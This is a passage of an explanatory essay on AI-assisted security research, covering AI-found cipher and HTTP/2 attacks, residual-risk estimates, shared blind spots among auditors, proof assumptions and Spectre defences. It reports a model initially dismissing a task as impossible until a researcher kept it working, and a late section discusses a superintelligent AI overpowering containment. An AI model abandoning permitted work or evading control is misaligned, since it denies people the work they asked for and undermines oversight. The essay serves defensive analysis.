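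That attack relies on a huge precomputed table of the patterns the middle rounds can produce. The attacker guesses the parts of the key that affect the outer rounds, uses the guess to strip those rounds away, and looks up the result in the table. A match suggests the guess was right. In the 2013 version, the attacker had to guess nine bytes of the key.

Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* describes how Mythos Preview removed the need to guess one of the nine bytes. In 2010, Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir had already avoided guessing another byte, which only changed the order of the values in a pattern. They compared patterns regardless of order, much as someone solving an anagram can sort the letters alphabetically instead of trying every arrangement. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that is also unaffected by a second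 byte, at the other end of the calculation. It called this the Möbius Bridge.

Since a byte has 256 possible values, the attack needs 256 times fewer guesses. At first, computing the fingerprint was slow enough to cancel this benefit, but the model found ways to speed it up. The total work falls from 2^99 operations to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how operations are counted, so the attack is about 200 to 800 times faster.

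The new attack is still completely impractical because the attacker must persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages with the same key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. The earlier attack needed just as many messages, so the headline figure overstates the progress. Nasr and Carlini also give a version that balances time, data and memory. It reduces the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, an improvement of about six and a half times.

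Green calls the AES result a small increment and finds it much less interesting than the HAWK attack. The AES result is a new variant in a line of human work that began in 2008. The idea is clever, but it does roughly what the 2010 paper did, applied to a different byte.

Nasr and Carlini describe the discovery as completely autonomous, which is true of the mathematics but not of the whole project. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) notes that the researchers built the system in which the model worked, and that the model did not decide to study AES or to publish the result. Anthropic also reports that the model at first dismissed any improvement as impossible, and a researcher had to keep it on the task. The researcher contributed no mathematics at that stage, but the model would not have found the attack without the decision to continue. Processor researchers faced the same obstacle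 before 2018, when many assumed that Intel must already have checked.

In the same announcement, Anthropic reported practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent. The LEA attack covers 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best published attack needed about 2^86 operations. Anthropic did not publish the full methods for these two attacks, so their originality is hard to judge.

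The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen reported solving, with AI help, previously unsolved challenge keys for McEliece, a different type of encryption. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* describes his method as a variant of an existing attack.

### Two old techniques combined

In June 2026 the security company Calif published an attack that can be run from a home computer and make a web server unusable within seconds. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* credits the idea to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which combined two techniques that had been public for about ten years. One makes a server set aside a lot of memory in response to very little data. The other keeps a connection open so that the server cannot release the memory.

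The attack worked on five widely used server programs, including Apache and nginx, in their default settings. An Openwall notice (2026) shows that a sixth, H2O, also needed a fix. Calif blames the shared specification, because independent teams had all followed it and made the same mistake.

The flaw clearly recurs across products, but both of its parts were already known, so its grade is "new combination". Calif calls the pairing "obvious once you see it" and knows of nobody who had used it against these servers before. The new version also bypasses a limit added to servers to stop the older memory attack.

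Experienced people can evidently anchor on known ideas too, as Calif's account shows. In 2012 its writer helped to break an earlier method of compressing web traffic, and then reviewed its replacement at Google, but missed the memory attack because they were concentrating on preventing the earlier attack.

Calif's account is less clear about how the work was divided. It says that Codex read the servers' code, recognised that the techniques could be combined and built the attack. Yet it credits Quang Luong with discovering the exploit, and two colleagues with confirming it on other servers. Calif does not explain how much Luong told Codex to look for. If he suggested combining old techniques, the result is weaker evidence that the model can find such combinations itself.

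### New places to measure a known leak

SCAgent, a system from researchers in Singapore and China, looks for side channels on iPhones. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an app with no special permissions can work out what the user is doing in other apps. Earlier researchers had shown that an app could do this by watching statistics such as memory and network use.

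A language model read Apple's documentation and proposed things to measure. The system then checked whether each proposal agreed with the documentation, whether an ordinary app could carry it out, and whether it revealed anything useful. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model made 80 proposals:

| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 39 |
| Revealed too little | 30 |
| Impossible for an app running in the background | 7 |
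| Blocked by the phone's separation of apps | 3 |
| Duplicate | 1 |

None of the 39 accepted measurements had appeared in earlier studies of iPhones. To count as useful, a measurement only had to do twice as well as random guessing. Some did far better, and one alone was right 93 percent of the time about which of 100 apps the user had opened. Using only new measurements, the full system identified the app 95 percent of the time and the website, also out of 100, 90 percent of the time. Blocking only the previously known measurements would therefore give users little protection.

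Xu and colleagues claim only to have found unreported places to measure, and say that the underlying effects, such as one program slowing another down, were already known. Most of the 39 are therefore new instances of a known class. A few may count as new variants because the app deliberately creates work for the phone and times it, which earlier iPhone studies had rarely tried.

People set the goal, defined what the spying app was allowed to do and gave the system the known measurements as examples. The model made the proposals, and this worked well because the system could test each one on a real phone.

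### Who did what

| Result | The machine's part | People's part | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request smuggling techniques | Proposed and tested them | Chose the subject and designed the oracle | New variants |
| Shared-Parser Confusion | Found examples and proposed the general cause | Recognised its importance and checked earlier work | New class within a known family, provisionally |
| HAWK | Found the symmetry and built the attack | Chose the target and had published most of the theory | New variant |
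| Seven-round AES | Found the fingerprint and made it fast enough | Chose the target, insisted on continuing and checked the result | New variant |
| HTTP/2 Bomb | Combined two techniques | Ran the project and confirmed the attack; guidance unclear | New combination |
| SCAgent | Proposed and tested measurements | Set the goal and the rules | Mostly new instances |

In every project, people chose the subject for the AI to study, and they always chose one where they already expected attacks to exist. When people discovered new kinds of attack themselves, choosing the subject was sometimes most of the discovery, as it was with the power consumption of smart cards. None of these projects tested whether an AI system would think of such a subject on its own, so the fact that the table contains no new family of attacks is weak evidence that AI cannot find one.

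The table also lists only published successes, mostly from people with a commercial or professional interest in the result, so it can't show how often such projects fail. But it does show that current systems can do more than repeat known attacks. In the HAWK and HTTP/2 cases, the AI connected public information in a way that specialists had missed.

### The cost of checking a new idea

Finding an attack can take much less time than confirming that it works. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, while two researchers spent several hundred hours over nearly a month checking that it was correct. They were not cryptography specialists, so experts might have been faster.

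The AES attack was difficult to check because nobody can run it, so Nasr and Carlini had to rely on smaller tests. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the fingerprint would reject wrong keys. They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. They timed the individual steps on the real cipher and used those measurements to calculate how much computation the full attack would take.

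The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm. The program recovers a HAWK-256 key and signs a message with it, and the official HAWK software then accepts or rejects the signature. Anyone with a suitable server can repeat this.

Green thinks verification has become the main bottleneck, because models produce many plausible but wrong results. Machine-checked proofs help, but an expert still has to confirm that the statement proved is the one that matters. Saarinen wants every AI-assisted attack to come with such a proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Another cryptographer, Daniel Apon, has called for a common standard for judging these claims before they overwhelm human reviewers.

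Kettle avoided most of this work by automating the evaluation of ideas. His system could discard thousands of bad candidates without taking up anybody's time. He advises researchers who want to avoid competition from AI to pick subjects where ideas are very hard to evaluate automatically.

An oracle can confirm that an attack works, but not that it is new. Kettle had to search for work that predated Shared-Parser Confusion and decide how much Tsai's overlapped with it. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit the parts of their attack to the right people, and remark that AI assistance makes attribution harder. A model can reuse an idea without naming its source, and only someone who knows the field well is likely to notice.

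A new class can also be hard to confirm because it may not be clear at first what an attacker could gain from it. Kettle knows that a server should not send two responses to one request, but he can't be sure response forking is a vulnerability until somebody finds a way to exploit it.

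## What a clean audit can and cannot prove

Somebody can test an attack that an AI auditor reports by running it, but if the auditor searches for a month and reports nothing, the system may be sound or the search may have missed something. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how much a search has missed, and a mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a flaw. Both methods depend on assumptions, and new classes of vulnerability have often come from assumptions that turned out to be false.

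### Estimating what a search has missed

While breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing worked out how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. His colleague I. J. Good later published the method. The Good-Turing estimate needs only the number of kinds seen exactly once (f₁) and the total number of observations (n):

chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁ / n

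If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 20 species appear in the log exactly once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species missing from the log is about 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. This estimate comes from imagining that any one of the logged birds arrived last. That bird would have been new only if the log contained no other bird of its species, which is true of 20 of the 1,000 birds.

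*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing. Each test is an observation, and a species is a behaviour of the program, such as the path a test takes through the code. If a fuzzer has run 10 million tests and seen 50 paths exactly once, the chance that the next test takes a new path is about 50 in 10 million, or 5 in a million. If nothing has crashed so far, a crash would also count as new behaviour, so the estimate is an upper limit on the residual risk, Böhme's term for the chance that the next test causes a crash.

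He tried the method on a widely used library for opening images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million tests and 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimate was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen below 1 in a million. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and another formula from ecology suggested it could never find more than about 5,408 paths.

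A figure such as 5 in a million applies to a single test, not the whole program. It implies that the fuzzer will find something new after about 200,000 more tests, which takes just over three minutes at 1,000 tests a second. To be 95 percent confident that a program fails on fewer than one input in a billion, a tester needs about three billion random tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Their argument concerns failures in normal use, but an attacker can choose the one input in a billion that fails.

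### What the estimate assumes

Good-Turing assumes that the next test is chosen in the same way as the earlier ones. Böhme says his figures hold only for inputs the fuzzer can produce. If it makes only small files, the estimate does not apply to large ones. An attacker who reads the code and writes one input by hand is not sampling as the fuzzer does, so the estimate is not an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success.

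The oracle also has to detect the behaviour. A fuzzer that records only paths and memory errors cannot detect that a program leaks a key through its timing, so its estimate of residual risk can fall almost to zero while the leak remains. Engineers could have fed a hundred million characters through Bell's wartime cipher machine, checked that it encrypted every one correctly, and calculated a tiny residual risk while an oscilloscope across the laboratory displayed the message.

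*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez and Diamond, 2025) extends risk estimates to some side channels. It covers fuzzers that look for the largest difference between runs that should look alike, and uses the statistics of rare extremes to estimate whether a longer search would find a larger one. But someone still has to decide which difference to measure, as with leakage contracts.

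The estimate can be badly wrong even for behaviour that the oracle can register. Coverage-guided fuzzers change how they choose tests as they learn, which breaks the first assumption. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for fuzzers that do not learn substantially understate the risk when applied to fuzzers that do. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

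For fuzzers that do not learn, the estimated chance of finding something new can instead be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test enters a rarely visited part of a program and touches about a thousand new pieces of code. If each piece counts as a species, the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts the tests that touched something no other test touched, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, this cut the typical error to about a fifth. With fuzzers that learn, however, an existing method's estimates were at least 100 times too low on all eight programs tested, and the new method's were typically about 30 times too high.

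The same arithmetic could work for an AI auditor. Suppose we run one auditor 200 separate times on the same program, and 8 flaws turn up in only one run each. The next run should then add about 8/200, or 0.04, new flaws. This estimate would apply only to that model with those tools and instructions, and would count only what the auditor or its reviewers recognise as flaws. If reviewers file every strange finding under the nearest familiar class, a similar estimate for new classes will be too low.

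### The cost of the next flaw

A defender might respond to a clean result by searching harder. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much this helps, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four processor-years of fuzzing. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines again, so the computing power needed for new discoveries grows exponentially.

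Each additional flaw takes exponentially more tests to find because some flaws are much harder to trigger than others. Imagine a program in which one test in 1,000 triggers the easiest flaw, one in 2,000 triggers the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. The tenth flaw appears once in 512,000 tests and the twentieth about once in 524 million, so each doubling of the search adds roughly one flaw. This exponential growth would not occur if all flaws were equally hard to trigger, but Böhme and Falk's measurements fit the pattern of uneven difficulty well.

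They describe a hypothetical case in which Google stops finding flaws with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five more. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer for the same time on 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google, would then find at most about five others.

The result applies only if the attacker uses the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk quote practitioners who objected that the difficulty of finding a flaw is not fixed, and that better ways of generating inputs or judging results can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. For example, adding AddressSanitizer let fuzzers detect Heartbleed, which no number of extra machines could have done.

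### Why several auditors can miss the same flaw

Another response is to hire more auditors, which helps only with flaws that at least one of them can recognise. If three auditors each miss one flaw in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in a thousand will escape all three. But if one flaw in twenty belongs to a kind that none of them recognises, the three together will miss at least 5 percent, and a fourth auditor with the same gap will not lower that minimum.

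Engineers once hoped to make software reliable in a similar way. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran all the programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and all were right more than 99 percent of the time. But programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated, and on some cases eight failed at once. The students had also given surprisingly similar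 answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's results on careless programming and testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that a NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, had since reached the same conclusion with other programs. Knight and Leveson had also noticed that programs could fail together because of seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code.

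Redundancy still helped. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs' mistakes had been unrelated, the average group would have failed on no more than about 1.5 in a million.

AI coding agents show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, whereas unrelated mistakes would have produced about 115 such cases. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference, since many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same cases.

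Most of the shared failures came from the program's check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in its group could outvote it. When two programs in a group made the same mistake, voting did not remove it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

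### Whether AI models share blind spots

The evidence on whether models miss the same things is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. If that trend continues, more accurate models may be less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For people it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. But the human figures come from other research, and forecasting is a special case because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

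Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, reached a less worrying result. If some models lack a piece of knowledge that others have, each model should tend to answer the questions that need it all correctly or all incorrectly. Across 24 models, Ali found little sign of this pattern after accounting for differences in overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters. However, the test relies on differences between models, so it cannot detect a gap that all 24 share.

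Research on vulnerabilities gives some support for using several models. In *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), each of five models detected some flaws that others missed. The format of the code also matters. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026), a detector that read ordinary source code raised more false alarms than detectors given diagrams of the program's structure, but caught flaws that they missed.

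*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) is more pessimistic, and attributes missed flaws to knowledge gaps that all its models share. Its main example is a file system flaw that its group of ten models missed. But the group reported a flaw only if at least six models agreed, and in one detection task four had judged the code correctly, so the voting rule discarded a correct finding. An audit doesn't need a majority vote, because one model's suspicion is enough if somebody can check it afterwards.

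Models' successes seem to overlap more when they repair flaws. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), the models mostly patched the same easy cases, and few produced a repair that no other model could.

All this research uses flaws of known kinds, so it supports running several models to find more flaws of those kinds. There is hardly any evidence about new classes. The closest is the AIMer test described earlier, in which all six models missed the same powerful attack. Another reason for concern is that models from different companies learn about vulnerabilities largely from the same public descriptions, none of which covers a class that nobody has discovered. Adding a fuzzer or a tester that measures hardware therefore seems a better way to get a different view than adding another language model.

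### What the seL4 proofs cover

A proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker writes by hand, so it avoids the sampling problem. One of the best-known examples in software is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core that keeps programs apart). Its developers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that the kernel behaves as its specification requires. They have also proved that it prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission. But they warn on the seL4 website that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

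seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take on trust. Several of the assumptions correspond to attacks covered earlier, although nobody needs to have carried out those attacks on seL4 for the comparison to be useful.

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code, in the ARM version, are correct | An ordinary programming mistake |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound state | An ordinary programming mistake |
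| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Rowhammer |
| The hardware runs within its operating conditions | A voltage or clock attack such as Plundervolt or CLKscrew |
| Other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory | A faulty or malicious device driver |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Cache timing or Spectre |

Only the proof of confidentiality needs the last assumption, and the developers write of it, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers leaks through the kernel's stored data but not through timing. A customer who reads only that seL4 has a proof of confidentiality could easily miss this limit. The seL4 project also says that some properties hold only on certain platforms and in certain configurations.

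### KRACK

The handshake in the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 looked unusually safe because researchers had published a proof of its security in 2005. In the handshake, a phone joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. The proof showed that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven, announced KRACK, an attack on the handshake. The phone starts using the key after the third message. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point may send the third one again, and many devices would then install the same key again. This reset a counter that must never repeat under one key. The cipher uses the key and the counter to produce a stream of random-looking data that hides each message. If the counter repeats, the same stream hides two messages, and an attacker can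 compare them to recover their contents.

KRACK did not contradict the proof, because the key remained secret and both sides were who they claimed to be. The researchers had modelled how the two sides agree on a key, but not what happens when a device installs it twice.

Vanhoef found the flaw while checking some code for another paper. He had read the code many times, but this time he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Cryptographers already knew that repeating a counter was dangerous, but Vanhoef found a new way to force the repeat through the handshake. Because the flaw was in the standard, it affected nearly every Wi-Fi device. It seems fair to grade it as a "new class within a known family".

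### SIKE

SIKE was designed to let two parties agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer could not work out. Its mathematical basis dates from 2011, and its designers entered it in an American standards competition in 2017. It advanced to the fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

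SIKE had a security proof too, but it showed only that breaking the scheme would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believed to be hard. In SIKE, each party starts from a public elliptic curve and follows a secret route to another curve, which it publishes. Finding the route from the two curves alone still seems to be hard. But each party also has to publish where its route takes certain points on the first curve, because otherwise the two parties could not arrive at the same key.

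Castryck and Decru showed that the extra points reveal the route. They used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about joining two curves into a higher-dimensional object. With it, an attacker can test a guess at one small part of the route without knowing the rest. Similarly, a lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 attempts.

Christophe Petit had given a warning in 2017, when he showed that similar extra points endangered some unusual variants of the scheme, although not SIKE itself. David Jao, one of SIKE's designers, said after the attack that somebody could have noticed it at any time, because it needed no new mathematics. The theorem was already 14 years old when the scheme's basis was published, so everything essential to the attack had been public for about 11 years. As with HAWK, years of review had passed without anyone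 combining the right published ideas.

The proof contained no error. It connected the scheme's security to a problem that turned out to be easy. An AI proof checker would have approved every step.

### What a proof is still worth

Proofs are still useful despite these failures. The seL4 proofs imply that the verified code has no buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences or memory leaks, whatever input it receives. Most of the published findings of AI auditors are memory errors like these. A clean fuzzing run on the same code would only provide an estimate of how likely errors are on inputs like those it tried.

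Proofs also make assumptions visible. The seL4 developers argue that a reviewer can concentrate on a few small, specific parts instead of many thousands of lines. The developers can then reduce the number of assumptions. The proof in *seL4*, an earlier paper on the kernel, depended on a correct compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). The developers have since removed that assumption on some processors by checking the compiler's output. Wi-Fi researchers made a similar improvement after the KRACK attack. In 2020 Cas Cremers and two colleagues published a more detailed model that included reinstalled keys, and proved that the repaired version of WPA2 resists the attack.

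A list of assumptions is less helpful for finding a class of vulnerability that nobody has imagined. The seL4 developers completed their first proof in 2009, five years before researchers publicly described Rowhammer. The proof assumed that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer violates that assumption, so it did not make the proof wrong. But a reviewer could not have learned from such a broad assumption to check whether reading one row of memory could change another.

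## Whether AI-led hardening gives false assurance against stronger attackers

An AI audit can have the same kind of gap as the seL4 proofs, which would matter most against an attacker more capable than the auditors. Hardening means repeatedly finding and repairing a system's flaws, and in AI-led hardening the auditors that do most of the searching are AI systems. The argument that this creates false assurance has four steps:

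1. AI auditors find the flaws they are able to find, and developers repair them.
2. A more capable attacker can find flaws that those auditors cannot.
3. Any flaws that remain are ones the auditors cannot see, and the attacker can see some of them.
4. A clean report from the auditors is therefore little evidence that this attacker will fail.

Let D be the set of flaws the auditors can find and A the set the attacker can find. Perfect repairs remove everything in D and leave the attacker with A \ D, the flaws in A but not in D. A clean report suggests that D is now empty. It is only indirect evidence about A \ D, in that careful developers probably make fewer mistakes of every kind.

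Hardening makes a system safer even if the AI auditors cannot detect any of the vulnerabilities that remain. If a colour-blind inspector at a fruit packer removes every dented or soft apple, most of the bad apples left will be discoloured. But there are no more discoloured apples than before, and the customer gets fewer bad apples overall. Hardening gives false assurance only if somebody concludes that the system has no vulnerabilities left.

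### Spectre defences that shared an assumption

The history of defences against Spectre is the best record of what happens after experts harden a system against the attacks they know. In the second variant of Spectre, an attacker trains the part of a processor that predicts where a program will jump next, so that the kernel briefly runs the wrong code and leaks data. Chip makers and operating-system developers have been adding defences since 2018, and researchers have kept getting past them. The table follows the history in Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, a 2026 MIT paper.

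| Defence | What it relied on | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline, which turns risky jumps into returns | Attackers cannot control predictions for returns | Retbleed (2022) showed that they can |
| jmp2ret, AMD's answer to Retbleed | Cleaning one shared return location is enough | Inception (2023) planted bad predictions from elsewhere |
| eIBRS, which separates the kernel's predictions from other programs' | Ordinary programs can no longer influence the kernel's predictions | Branch History Injection (2022) did so through the record of recent jumps |
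| Clearing that record on entry to the kernel | Harmful training comes from outside the kernel | Training Solo (2025) used the kernel's own code |
| saferet, AMD's answer to Inception | Nothing disturbs the predictor between cleaning and use | Interrupt Injection (2026) disturbed it |

Some of these defences failed despite being built correctly. VUSec's *Training Solo* describes an attack on the core assumption behind separating predictions, which works even when the separation is "implemented perfectly". Other defences blocked only the obvious route. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich examined the separation between virtual machines and their host. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, existing hardware defences covered the most obvious case, in which a guest machine controls the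 host's predictions, but the separation as a whole was incomplete.

Trujillo and Yan noticed that most of the defences clean or fence off the predictor a little before the processor uses it. An attacker can interfere in that gap, which everyone had assumed was impossible. A processor often pauses to handle an interrupt, a small routine task such as a timer going off, and an ordinary program can set a timer. If the interrupt falls in the gap, the kernel's code for handling it can spoil the predictor again.

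With saferet, the gap is only two instructions long and usually lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. The researchers still exploited it often enough to read kernel memory on an AMD Zen 2 machine at about five bytes a second, with all the default defences on. They found the file that holds the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts. On Intel chips, they caused wrong predictions in the kernel but did not build a complete attack. One of Intel's built-in protections held on one generation of chips and failed on another.

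AMD has since released a patch. The same fix could make the attack on Intel chips easier, because that attack needs the interrupt to leave the predictor in a consistent state, and an extra cleaning would make that state more consistent.

This is good evidence for the third and fourth steps. Several defences that looked different relied on the same unstated assumption, so comparing them would not have exposed it. But Trujillo and Yan are not superhuman attackers. They also point out that their idea closely resembles a well-known kind of software flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. An auditor who applied that idea to processors could have found the gap years earlier. The record therefore shows that defenders missed what their equals later found, but it doesn't show how much more a far stronger attacker would find.

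The published record is also biased, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts to break a defence. The patch based on KAISER still blocks the original Meltdown attack, and it does not depend on anticipating every way to misuse a predictor.

### A detector built for the previous attack

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs small programs called Workers for its customers. To save time and memory, it runs thousands of customers' Workers in one operating-system process, which makes Spectre a particular danger. In 2021 researchers working with the company showed that one Worker could read another's memory at about 120 bits an hour.

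Cloudflare reasoned that, at that speed, the contents of memory would probably change before an attacker found anything interesting, especially since the company restarts the software at least once a week. It decided not to rely on this argument and built a detector that checks for signs of Spectre and moves suspicious programs into separate processes.

*A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* (Schwarzl and Pedersen, August 2026) described an attack that got past the detector. The attack leaked up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate, with more than 99 percent accuracy. The detector isolated a program only after its current run had finished, and the attackers could make a run last for hours. Their program also generated so much network traffic that it looked like an ordinary busy Worker. The researchers attacked only Workers they controlled, and Cloudflare had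 fixed the problem before they published.

The 2021 assessment was reasonable for the attack it examined. The later attackers combined techniques that other researchers had published in the meantime, so they did not need a new class of vulnerability. An attacker may be stronger simply because three more years of published research are available. The company was also right, as it turned out, not to trust the low speed.

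### Effects that nobody modelled

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the second step much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI far more capable than all of humanity to win any conflict, partly by using facts about the world that its opponents don't know. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, they call trying to counter or contain such a system "a dicey affair".

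In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky compared this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the plans for an air conditioner. The reader could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because nobody had yet worked out the physics. If an attack worked like that, auditors could examine the cause and see nothing wrong.

History supports part of this claim, since the leaking cipher machine, power analysis and Rowhammer all involved products that competent engineers had considered sound. More such effects probably remain undiscovered. But all three discoveries required instruments as well as thought, so an attacker who can think better but cannot experiment on the target or a similar machine may make little progress.

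An attacker also has to be able to reach the effect. Most attacks on processors require the attacker to run code on the victim's machine, which a pacemaker or an industrial controller with fixed software may never allow. A more intelligent attacker would still face noisy measurements, although Cloudflare's experience shows that a better method can extract much more information from the same measurements.

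In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from September 2025, Collier mainly objects that the book leaves assumptions undefended. In her reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other systems cannot monitor or counter. They also give only two sentences to the idea that AI will jump rapidly from below human ability to far above it. Collier thinks their certainty depends on such a jump, though Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on one.

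Notes for a 2026 computer security class at MIT say that nobody gets the defences right at the first attempt, so engineers have to design, watch attacks and update. That method works if attackers improve gradually, as they did with Spectre, because each attack exposes an assumption while the damage is still limited. It fails if the first attack to expose an assumption is also decisive, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". The history of vulnerability research can't settle which will happen, because the attackers in it were all human and only recently had help from AI.

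### When defenders search first

In everyday cases the second step may be false, because defenders can use a better model than the attacker has. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders that advantage. Intel joined, and Manoharan (2026) writes in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* that the company would use Mythos Preview on drivers and firmware, and for exploratory work on some hardware. He expects attackers to get the same abilities eventually.

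Defenders usually have the source code and design documents too. They can build a program with extra checks, such as those AddressSanitizer adds, which is much harder with only the finished product. This advantage may shrink, because Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects AI tools to soon be good enough to find flaws in commercial software from a copy of the product alone.

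Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox after Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22. The gap was even larger when the models tried to exploit flaws. Schneier's essay with David Lie, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, reports that Mythos produced 181 usable attacks and Anthropic's previous leading model only two. The searches may have differed in effort as well as skill. Still, if Mozilla had stopped after repairing the first 22 flaws, it would have had little protection against an attacker with the later model. Mozilla had early access to that model, so in this case the defenders got ahead of attackers.

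Schneier and Lie argue that language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel. Medical devices, industrial controllers and the systems of small banks are less familiar to them. An expert in one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks and find flaws that the model developer's engineers would miss. Such an attacker would be stronger than the auditor, even though both use the same model.

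Searching for vulnerabilities with a new model before its public release is a good defense against criminals who have to wait for that release. But the original argument concerns governments with better private models and AI systems more capable than any the defenders can run, and searching first does not address either threat.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Dan Geer, an American security expert, asked in a 2014 speech whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces what is left for an attacker if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense.

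Suppose a program has 20 flaws, defenders repair 18 of them, and an attacker independently picks three of the original 20 at random. The chance that defenders have repaired all three is about 72 percent. If the program started with 2,000 flaws and defenders still repaired only 18, the chance would be less than one in a million.

In a 2005 paper, Eric Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in public records of flaws in several operating systems and found at best weak evidence that discoveries were slowing down. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, where people reported flaws in the oldest code less and less often over seven and a half years. The falling rate showed that people were running out of flaws they could find, but the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview later found in OpenBSD must have been there during that study.

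Mozilla argued in 2026 that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can hope to find them all. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, makes the related point that attackers will never again be able to use the 271 flaws. There is some evidence that a program can nearly run out of flaws. For example, Mythos Preview at first found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which is much smaller and had already been checked thoroughly.

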